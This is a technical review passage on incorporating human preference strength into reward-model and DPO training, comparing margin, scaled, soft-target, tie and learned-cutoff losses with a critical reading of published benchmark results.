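The Bradley-Terry model treats the share of votes an answer wins and the strength of people's preference for it as interchangeable. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives the usual interpretation, in which every answer has a fixed value and people's judgments differ from it only by random biases. A bigger gap in value then overcomes more people's biases and wins more votes. The typo example doesn't fit this interpretation, because a tiny improvement wins every vote.

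Winner-only data can also hide how raters disagree. An 80 percent win rate for A could mean that every rater leans toward A but sometimes picks B, or that 80 percent of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot reveal the mix of preferences among raters, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some raters have no real preference and answer only because the task requires it.

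### How closely strength tracks agreement

Strength and agreement are related in practice, but not closely enough to justify the 75 percent figure. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audited HelpSteer3 by withholding one rater's judgment on pairs where the other raters all favored the same answer. The stronger the other raters' preferences, the more often the withheld rater agreed. The paper cautions that this does not show that the grades are equally spaced or work as probabilities.

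In *DesignPref* (2025), designers compared pairs of user interfaces on a four-level scale. Types of screen that drew strong preferences more often also had more agreement about the winner (r = 0.77). But two designers agreed on the winner only 62 percent of the time. The mix of grades would imply 81 percent agreement if a weaker preference meant that 75 percent of people agreed on the winner and a stronger one meant that everyone did.

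People don't always agree with themselves, either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer again in 17 of 29 cases (59 percent) where they had first called it slightly better, and in 34 of 46 (74 percent) where they had called it much better. With so small a sample, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless dropped the slight preferences from their main analysis, which left 291 of 673 comparisons with a winner.

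Kaufmann and colleagues compared rater agreement and stated preference strength as training signals on MultiPref. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts pairs by a signal of preference strength and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the stronger pairs. Agreement among the four raters improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Each rater's own "slight" or "clear" label improved it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The comparison is not entirely even, because the agreement signal combines four people's judgments and the stated strength comes from one. A team with several votes per pair should therefore keep the vote counts even if it also collects grades.

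## Does adding preference strength to the usual loss help?

Adding preference strength to the loss has helped a little in some experiments and not at all in others. In a 70-billion-parameter reward model, counting strong preferences more heavily raised accuracy on a benchmark from 91.5 to 92.7 percent, while requiring a larger reward difference for them had no effect. The methods rank differently in other experiments, and few researchers repeated their training runs to see how much the results vary.

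### Margins, weights and ratings

Write d for the reward difference, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. Let m be a number that grows with preference strength, such as 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Then:

Plain loss = −log σ(d)

Margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

Scaled loss = −m × log σ(d)

Regression loss = (predicted rating − human rating)², for each answer separately

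The margin loss from *Llama 2* (2023) requires the chosen answer to outscore the rejected one by more when the preference is stronger. With a margin of 3, a chosen answer that leads by 3 has a loss of 0.69, the same as a tie under the usual loss.

Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss with HelpSteer2-Preference. It counts a "much better" pair three times as much as a "slightly better" one, as if the pair appeared three times in the training data, but it doesn't require any particular gap between the two responses' scores. Slight preferences make up 43 percent of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference but at most 27 percent of the total weight under this loss. Llama 3's rule of dropping weak preferences takes the same idea further by giving them zero weight.

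Regression trains a model to predict ratings instead of comparisons. Suppose a model predicts helpfulness ratings of 3 and 2 for two answers that people rated 4 and 2. Training raises the first prediction and leaves the second unchanged. The scores stay close to the raters' scale, so a team can use them to keep only answers above, say, a 3. Bradley-Terry scores aren't tied to that scale. Wang and colleagues' best model produced Bradley-Terry scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or worse of its pair. The drawback of regression is that it treats the steps between ratings as equal.

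### One pair under each loss

The gradient, or slope of the loss, determines how hard training pushes the reward difference up or down. This table gives the push for one pair at different values of d. The soft target is 0.75, one possible value for "slightly better".

| Current d | Plain | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 | Scaled by 3 | Soft target of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 2.19 | 0.48 |
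| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.24 |

When the model scores the right answer 1 point above the wrong one, a margin of 3 and a scale of 3 produce gradients of similar size, 0.88 and 0.81. But if the model scores the wrong answer higher by 1, the gradient from scaling is more than twice the margin's. If it scores the right answer higher by 3, the margin's gradient is more than three times as large as the one from scaling. So the scaled loss concentrates on mistakes about clear pairs, while the margin loss also widens gaps that are already in the right direction.

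At a difference of 1, the soft target barely pushes, because the model already predicts a 73 percent chance that the chosen answer wins and the target is 75 percent. The push reaches zero at a difference of 1.10 and reverses beyond that. Under the other losses in the table, the push shrinks but never reaches zero, so training on this pair alone would increase the difference without limit. This is true of the scaled loss at every strength, so the difference grows faster for a "much better" pair than for a "slightly better" one, but the formula does not give it a larger final value.

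Soft targets give each preference strength its own stopping point. Afsharrad and colleagues cite targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four levels of preference, which correspond to reward differences of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

When raters disagree, the margin and scaled losses also settle at a finite reward difference. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer A, 20 percent prefer B, and all of them give the same strength. The scaled loss settles at a difference of 1.39, just as the plain loss does, because it multiplies the loss on every comparison by the same number. A margin of 1 raises the difference to 2.15, and a margin of 3 raises it to 4.10, which would mean a 98 percent preference for A if read as a win rate. A team that uses margins therefore can't read its reward differences as win rates.

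If the two sides' preferences differ in strength, the scaled loss works as a weighted vote. If the 80 percent find A slightly better and the 20 percent find B much better, their total weights are 0.8 and 0.6, and the learned difference between A and B falls to 0.29.

Wang and colleagues compare loss values to explain why scaling might work better than a margin. If the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher in a "much better" pair, the margin loss is 2.13, the same as if it scores the preferred response 1 point lower in a "slightly better" pair. The scaled losses for these cases are 0.94 and 1.31. The researchers suggest that the high margin loss on the correct prediction could lead the model away from it. The gradient for that pair still points in the right direction, though, so any harm would have to come from the effect on other pairs.

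### The comparison on HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues tested these losses on the same prompts and answers, starting each time from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories and averages the category scores. One category, Chat-Hard, contains pairs in which both answers are fairly good.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
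|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
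| The same, extrapolated | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The model in the last row comes from extending the change in weights between the regression model and the scaled model by a factor of 1.52.

The scaled loss beat the plain loss by 1.2 points when the models were trained from scratch and by 1.0 when they started from the regression model. The margin loss matched the plain loss from scratch and beat it by 0.3 points after regression. Although the plain and margin models trained from scratch had the same average, the margin model scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning, where the plain model scored best of the three.

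Regression on the ratings did as well as the scaled loss without using the comparisons. It may have had more data. After removing ties and contested tasks, the team had 6,766 comparison pairs for training, while the ratings covered both answers to about 10,000 prompts.

Ratings and comparisons seem to complement each other. When Wang and colleagues used pairs built from the ratings for the second stage, the score was 92.9, no better than with regression alone. With the real comparisons, it was 93.7.

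### How much a one-point gap shows

An accuracy of about 92 percent on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of half a percentage point, before counting variation between training runs. The researchers tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four saved versions of each model, and reported only the highest RewardBench score for each loss. This selection inflates all the scores somewhat. The extrapolated model had a further advantage because the researchers also searched for the best extrapolation factor, first in steps of 0.1 and then 0.01.

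One of the team's checks gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. The team removed 42 prompts that shared some wording with RewardBench prompts and retrained its best unextrapolated model, whose score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Those prompts were less than half a percent of the data, and many overlapped only in a stock opening phrase, so much of the drop may be ordinary variation. The 0.4-point drop is as large as the gain from extrapolation and a third as large as the gain from scaling.

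The scaled loss probably helped here, since it scored about a point higher in both comparisons. The evidence that it beats regression, or that margins beat the plain loss, is much weaker.

RewardBench also checks only whether the model scores the better answer higher. A model that scores every better answer 0.1 higher gets a perfect result, and so does one whose score gaps match how strongly people prefer each answer. Training on preference strength can improve a model's result only by helping it rank more pairs correctly.

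For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues adopted the scaled loss because of the earlier result and did not repeat the comparison. They stopped using RewardBench because the best models were scoring above 95 percent, which left little room for improvement, and because some of its pairs contained clues to the better answer. In the math problems, for example, the correct and incorrect answers presented their final results in different formats.

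The team switched to two harder tests, including RM-Bench, where the worse answer is sometimes longer or better formatted. The extrapolated model scored 94.1 on RewardBench but 70.7 on RM-Bench, and only 48.0 on the RM-Bench pairs where style favored the worse answer.

### Smaller models, different winners

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the margin, scaled and soft-target losses on two datasets, with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are the overall scores, in percent:

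| Data and model | RewardBench: margin | scaled | soft | RM-Bench: margin | scaled | soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 |
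| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 |

Scaling beat margins in five of six cases on RewardBench but in only two of six on RM-Bench. With Llama on HelpSteer2, the closest match to the 70B experiment, margins beat scaling on both benchmarks. Soft targets came first in three of the twelve comparisons but had the lowest average on each benchmark, despite their finite stopping points. Their fixed probabilities may have been poor guesses for these raters.

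The table has no column for the plain loss, which ignores strength, so it can't show whether any of the three improved on it. But it suggests that the 70B ranking doesn't hold for other models and tests.

### Llama 2's margins and Llama 3's decision

*Llama 2* did compare margins with the plain loss, using Meta's own held-out helpfulness data. The team tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for its four levels of preference, and then a larger set of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often the reward model picked the answer that people preferred:

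| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain averaged half a point and was largest, at 1.6 points, on the clearest pairs. Meta considered those pairs the most important for improving the chat model, so the average may understate the benefit. But the test set had at most 14,000 pairs, so each average has a standard error of at least 0.4 points.

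Margins also pushed the reward model's scores toward two extremes, and the larger margins did so more. Meta warned that this could affect later reinforcement learning, which uses the scores and can be sensitive to how they are distributed.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives no figures for its finding that margins helped less as the data grew, and it doesn't say that margins did harm. The benefit started at half a point, so a small drop would have been enough to erase it.

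The Llama 3 team's other choices also made margins less useful. The team merged the top two levels of preference and discarded the rest, so every remaining pair would have had the same margin, however strong the preference. Even without that filter, the margin loss would have become more like the plain one over time. As Llama 2's chat models improved, raters marked more pairs as negligibly different, and those pairs had a margin of zero.

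### Preference strength without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It treats the following quantity as an answer's reward:

Reward = β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

The reward difference d then goes into the same plain loss, and a team can add a margin or a weight in the same way. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes several such methods as one formula, −log σ(d − γ). The methods differ in how they define the reward and the margin γ.

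A margin now changes the language model directly. If β is 0.1, a reward difference of 1 means that training has multiplied the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's by about 22,000. A margin of 3 requires a factor of about ten trillion. These factors accumulate over every token, or piece of a word, in an answer, so the change per token can be much smaller. This also makes a given margin easier to reach with long answers.

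*MixDPO* (2026) criticizes most methods for using one value of β for every pair, which implies that every preference is equally decisive.

Wang and colleagues also tried the three losses in DPO, on the HelpSteer2 pairs:

| Loss | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Margin | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Scaled | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |
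| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% |

They conclude that scaled DPO did best and that this shows the importance of modeling preference strength. The data don't support this, because the AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.7 points and the Arena Hard scores have margins of error of about 2.7. All three versions also did worse on Arena Hard than the model they started from. Reinforcement learning with the team's best reward model reached 57.6 percent on AlpacaEval and 85.0 percent on Arena Hard, so the choice of training method mattered far more than the choice of loss.

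*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports a larger gain, but only when margins are part of a bigger package. The researchers trained models on HelpSteer3's human grades and had a separate reward model compare their answers with those of plain DPO. These are the win rates on 800 prompts, where 50 percent means no improvement:

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
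| Margin set by preference strength | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO, an earlier margin method | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| SimPO, which adjusts for length but ignores strength | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Margin, length adjustment and prompt scale | 61.5% | 65.3% |

Adding only a margin gave the small model no measurable advantage and the larger one a modest advantage, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 51.4 to 58.2. The full method also divides each answer's reward by the answer's length and adds a prompt scale, a number between 0.5 and 2 that a small network predicts from the prompt. The scale is meant to account for prompts on which preferences are less certain. In the version in the table, a larger scale makes the loss less sensitive to whether the reward difference is above or below the margin.

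Most of the gain seems to come from these additions. Without the prompt scale, the 8B version with a margin and length adjustment won 56.6 percent of the time, slightly less than SimPO. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, that version scored 17.8 percent, compared with 15.3 for SimPO and 21.6 for the full method. Preference strength may still help the full method indirectly, because the researchers use the margins when fitting the prompt scale.

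Each model had only one training run, and the confidence intervals cover the choice of prompts but not the variation between runs. Changing the prompts could also matter, since the plain margin method won 58.1 percent of the time on a first set of 400 prompts and 54.8 percent on the 800.

### Comparing preferences with each other

Using margins requires giving each preference strength a number in the units of the reward. *iREPO* (Le, Shu and colleagues, 2024) derives this number from votes. It trains the model so that the reward difference between two answers matches the log-odds of the share of annotators who prefer the first. If 75 percent prefer it, the target is 1.10, the same stopping point as for a soft target of 0.75. A unanimous vote would give an infinite target, so the method needs some annotators to disagree. Lambert lists other direct methods that use reward margins, including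 REBEL, which also has a regression loss.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, argue that people are poorly calibrated when they rate preference strength on a scale. They propose asking people which of two preferences is stronger instead. The current reward difference of the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger pair. If the stronger pair has a reward difference of 1, the push on it is 0.73 when the weaker pair's difference is 2, and 0.31 when the weaker pair's difference is 0.2.

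The test used Llama 3.2 3B and UltraFeedback, whose scores determined which preference was stronger. Each method ran with six random seeds. One version compared every pair with two weaker ones, so that all pairs had equal influence. It picked the winner about 8 percentage points more often than the best of the ordinary methods, including one that used the actual score gaps as margins. However, the labels came from consistent scores, and people might find it much harder to judge which of two preferences about unrelated prompts is stronger.

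A second version chose pairs at random, which gave strong preferences more influence. It picked the winner less often overall, but its reward differences tracked the true score gaps more closely, and it beat all the ordinary methods on RewardBench. The first version gained accuracy on weak preferences but lost some on strong ones. Chittepu and colleagues found that this change can make the model's own answers worse, even as it gets better at picking winners.

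## What changes when the cutoffs are learned from the data?

If a reward model learns the cutoffs between grades, nobody has to decide in advance how much more "much better" counts than "slightly better", and the model can assign a probability to ties. It is less clear that this makes the reward model better. In the main experiments, learned cutoffs beat the best of the margin, scaled and soft-target losses in 7 of 12 comparisons. In the one experiment that included the plain Bradley-Terry loss, learned cutoffs led to about a third fewer errors than that loss.

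### Two models of a tie

In the Bradley-Terry model, one of the two answers always wins. Statisticians have two standard ways to add ties, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write in terms of the reward difference d. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that judges can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α, and call such pairs a tie. Davidson proposed in 1970 that the odds of A winning rather than B should stay as they are in the Bradley-Terry model, with the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

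Rao-Kupper: A wins with probability σ(d − α), B wins with probability σ(−d − α), and a tie gets the rest

Davidson: A wins, tie and B wins have probabilities in the ratio e^(d/2) : 2ν : e^(−d/2)

Chen and colleagues set α to 1.10 and ν to 1, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. The models then give:

| d | Rao-Kupper: A wins | Tie | B wins | Davidson: A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
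| 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 87.0% | 11.4% | 1.6% | 66.8% | 29.8% | 3.3% |

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) point out in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that Davidson's model is exactly the Bradley-Terry model once ties are set aside. When A's reward is 1 higher than B's, A wins 73 percent of the untied comparisons in Davidson's model and 81 percent in the Rao-Kupper model. If raters behave as Davidson assumed, a team can discard ties and still recover the right reward differences, though from less data, but if they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, discarding ties inflates a difference of 1 to 1.47.

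Forcing raters to pick a winner has the opposite effect. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume the Rao-Kupper model and suppose that raters who see a tie toss a coin. A Bradley-Terry model trained on their choices underestimates every difference. When α is 1.10, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.77 and one of 3 becomes 2.54. They prove that the error can't exceed log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), where θ is e^α, which is 0.51 here. The order of the answers never changes, so a benchmark that checks only which answer scores higher wouldn't reveal the problem.

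WebGPT's 50/50 labels for ties cause the same shrinkage, because the average loss is the same as with coin tosses. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, find it acceptable to count a tie as half a win and half a loss if the goal is only to estimate strengths. However, raters may not break ties at random. Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference were told to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers, which would teach a reward model to favor brevity.

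### Ties in direct preference optimization

Three papers from 2024 put these models into DPO, and all three built their ties from automatic scores or model judgments, not human ones.

Chen and colleagues studied translation and summarization. For translation, they generated 32 English versions of each Chinese sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair. Translation quality fell when they trained ordinary DPO on the tied pairs with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO used the same ties but matched the quality of DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the starting model.

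The Rao-Kupper version of DPO correctly identified 71.7 percent of held-out ties, compared with 33.1 percent for DPO trained only on clear pairs. But it correctly identified fewer of the clear pairs, 74.5 percent compared with 87.1 percent. When two translations were tied, DPO trained only on clear pairs assigned a probability near 1 to one being better.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, used 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Up to 30 percent were ties, where GPT-4 had given both answers the same overall score. Their Rao-Kupper version of DPO picked winners more accurately than standard DPO with both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. It also beat DPO when the data had no ties. Without ties, its loss is −log σ(d − α), which is a margin loss with the same margin for every pair, so at least part of the benefit does not depend on ties.

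Liu, Ge and Zhu used Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B to find ties in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. In more than 160,000 pairs, Llama found 847 ties and Qwen found 3,553. The researchers then trained Pythia 2.8B on mixtures with different shares of ties. The advantage of the Rao-Kupper version over DPO grew with the share of ties and was largest when every pair was a tie. In DPO every reward difference starts at exactly zero, and the loss for a tie has no slope there, so a model trained only on ties should never move from its starting point. The all-ties result therefore shows that training on nearly arbitrary winners does harm, but it doesn't show that a model learns anything from ties.

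They also tried correcting for the shrinkage in data without ties, which raised accuracy from 53.3 to 60.4 percent with a 160-million-parameter model. All four reported accuracies are whole multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test on about 240 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 55.8 percent of decided comparisons with Llama as the judge and 53.7 percent with Qwen.

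### From three outcomes to seven grades

The Rao-Kupper model has two cutoffs, at −α and α. Afsharrad and colleagues extend it to the seven grades of the HelpSteer datasets, from −3 to +3, by using six. Their model, an ordered logit, assumes that a rater perceives the reward difference plus some random noise and reports the segment in which the result falls:

Probability of a grade = σ(upper cutoff − d) − σ(lower cutoff − d)

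Loss for one pair = −log of the probability of the grade that the rater gave

The lowest and highest grades have segments that extend to infinity. Suppose the cutoffs are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with matching negative ones, and the reward difference is currently 1. The last column shows how hard training pushes the difference up or down for each grade the rater might have given:

| Grade for the first answer | Segment | Probability | Push on d |
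|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse | below −2.5 | 0.03 | −0.97 |
| Worse | −2.5 to −1.5 | 0.05 | −0.89 |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.11 | −0.74 |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.44 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Better | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Much better | above 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

If the difference is 1 and the rater said "slightly better", training leaves it alone, because 1 is the middle of that segment. If the rater said "much better", training pushes about as hard as the scaled loss with a weight of 3. The plain Bradley-Terry loss would push by 0.27 in both cases. As with soft targets, every grade except the two extremes has a stopping point, but here training determines where it is. The cutoffs also move during training, so if raters often say "much better" at a difference of 1, the top cutoff comes down.

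Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which asks separately whether the difference lies above each of the six cutoffs and adds up the six logistic losses. This loss penalizes distant mistakes more than the ordered logit does. If the rater said "much worse" in the example, the all-threshold loss would push the difference down with a strength of 3.9, while the ordered logit's push can never exceed 1. The paper's printed formula for the all-threshold loss puts "slightly better" in the same segment as a tie. If the code did the same, the results below understate how well the method works.

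In the ordered logit, a tie means that two answers are close in quality. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) warns that tie models come from settings where ties are a minority of outcomes and occur between near-equals, and that these models may not suit data where "neither" means something else. HelpSteer2's zeros come from averaging the ratings of people who disagreed, so some of those pairs may be close in quality, but for others, people may prefer different answers.

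The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for each rating level instead of a single score, and it does not compare differences.

### Symmetric cutoffs

Afsharrad and colleagues' main version forces the negative cutoffs to mirror the positive ones, so calling A "much better" than B requires the same reward difference as calling B "much better" than A. This leaves three cutoffs to learn instead of six. They prove that the cutoffs must be symmetric if swapping the answers changes only the sign of raters' grades.

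Raters might violate this assumption if they favor whichever answer they read last. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. But Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the raters were not biased.

Symmetric cutoffs scored higher than independent ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. But some of the gaps are surprisingly large. With Zephyr on HelpSteer2, adding three free parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model lowered one benchmark score from 63.7 to 57.3 percent. Unstable training seems a likelier explanation for a drop that large than how symmetric the raters' preferences are.

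### Why the cutoffs can grow without limit

Doubling all the rewards and cutoffs leaves every pair in the same segment but makes the model more confident. In the example, the probability of "slightly better" rises from 0.24 to 0.46 with doubling, and to 0.99 with a tenfold increase. So if the model has placed every training pair in the right segment, the loss keeps falling as the scale grows, and no finite solution minimizes it. Butler and Whelan describe the same problem in the plain Bradley-Terry model and in its extension to ties, so it is not specific to learned cutoffs.

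Raters' disagreements would normally keep the cutoffs from growing indefinitely, but a language model that sees the same pairs eight times can memorize many of them. On HelpSteer3, the model eventually predicted about 85 percent of its training grades exactly. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared cutoffs. Without the penalty, the cutoffs grew throughout training. With λ at 1 they settled early, and with λ at 0.1 they settled after a series of sudden jumps. The penalty also keeps the rewards small, because they have to fit between the cutoffs.

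Learned cutoffs still require some manual choices. The researchers picked λ separately for each model and dataset, and they don't describe comparable tuning of the margins, weights and soft targets in the other losses.

### Results on two benchmarks

Afsharrad and colleagues tested learned cutoffs on the same models and datasets as the margin, scaled and soft-target losses. The "best hand-set" column shows the highest score among those three losses. All scores are percentages:

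| Data and model | RewardBench: best hand-set | Symmetric cutoffs | All-threshold | RM-Bench: best hand-set | Symmetric cutoffs | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 65.1 | 65.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 80.0 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 60.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 80.7 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 61.4 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.5 | 80.7 | 76.4 | 67.3 | 67.6 | 64.8 |
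| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 75.6 | 74.9 | 68.7 | 62.0 | 60.1 | 56.5 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 73.0 | 76.4 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 55.3 |

Symmetric cutoffs scored best in three of six cases on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. With Mistral on HelpSteer2, the scaled loss scored 80.0 on RewardBench, compared with 77.9 for symmetric cutoffs.

A team has to choose a loss before seeing the results, so comparing learned cutoffs with the best of three hand-set losses, picked afterward, is a harsh test. Averaged over the six cases, symmetric cutoffs scored 78.5 on RewardBench, against 76.8 for the scaled loss, the best hand-set loss on that benchmark. On RM-Bench they averaged 63.8, against 62.8 for the margin loss. A team that doesn't know which loss suits its model would therefore do slightly better with learned symmetric cutoffs. The all-threshold loss did worse on average than the scaled loss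 on both benchmarks.

These results again leave out plain Bradley-Terry training, so they can't show how much the grades are worth compared with winner-only labels.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

Each score comes from a single training run, but an experiment with deliberately corrupted labels gives some idea of the variation between runs. Afsharrad and colleagues trained the Llama model on HelpSteer2 after changing some of its labels in one of two ways. They either moved a label one grade up or down at random, or replaced it with a random grade. These are the RewardBench averages:

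| Share of labels changed | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one grade gave a higher score than moving three-quarters of them. More noise can't really have helped, so differences of 3 or 4 points can arise by chance, and most of the leads in the main results are smaller than that.

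The one-grade shifts went up or down with equal probability, so they created no consistent bias for the learned cutoffs to absorb, although the paper calls the shifts "systematic" and says the cutoffs absorbed them. A one-grade shift also never turns a win into a loss, because "slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie. The model therefore kept nearly all the information about which answer won but lost much of the information about how strongly it was preferred. Its accuracy still held up, which suggests that exact grades add little to this benchmark score. However, a rough distinction between strong and weak preferences survives the shifts and may still help.

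### Predicting the grade itself

Learned cutoffs allow a more direct test, which is to predict the grade that people gave a new pair. Afsharrad and colleagues did this with 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2. For comparison, they took finished models trained with the other losses, froze them, and fitted cutoffs to their reward differences afterward:

| Model | Exact grade | Within one grade | Within two | Average error |
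|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs learned during training | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |
| Soft targets, cutoffs fitted afterward | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Margin, cutoffs fitted afterward | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Scaled, cutoffs fitted afterward | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |

In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22 percent of pairs have an overall grade of 0 and another 33 percent have a slight preference, so always predicting a tie would be exactly right about 22 percent of the time and within one grade about 55 percent of the time. The model with learned cutoffs clearly beats this baseline, but not by much on exact grades.

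All three models with cutoffs fitted afterward do worse than always predicting a tie. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that cutoffs have to be learned together with the rewards. But they fitted the cutoffs in these three models on the same pairs that trained the reward models, where reward differences may differ greatly from those on new pairs. On the training pairs, the margin model was within one grade 77.8 percent of the time. Fitting the cutoffs on a few hundred held-out pairs would be easy and much fairer.

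The paper's main text also gives higher figures for HelpSteer3's validation pairs, about 55 percent exact and 85 percent within one grade. HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many training pairs. Its grades also cluster near −2 and +2 for most kinds of prompt, so a model that picks the right winner can probably often guess the strength of the preference too.

### The one comparison with plain Bradley-Terry

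Afsharrad and colleagues compared symmetric cutoffs with the plain loss once, using Llama and HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the plain model scored the worse answer higher in 433 pairs, and the model with learned cutoffs did so in 282, or 35 percent fewer. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse answer higher by 3.83 on average and by as much as 20. With learned cutoffs, the average was 0.50 and the maximum was about 2.5.

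The reduction in errors is the stronger result, but it has two weaknesses. First, 282 errors on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs would mean an accuracy of 90.6 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the 84.3 percent in the main results, even allowing for RewardBench weighting its four categories equally. Second, the model with learned cutoffs probably had more training data. About 1,900 of its 8,677 training pairs are ties, which the plain loss can't use unless it treats them as 50/50. Some of the improvement may come from keeping the ties, which a model with only three outcomes could also have done.

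The 87 percent reduction in the size of the errors is much harder to interpret. The paper compares raw reward differences without putting the two models on a common scale. The penalty on the cutoffs keeps rewards small in the model that learns them, but the plain model has no comparable constraint. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by ten would reduce its average error from 3.83 to 0.38 without changing any rankings.

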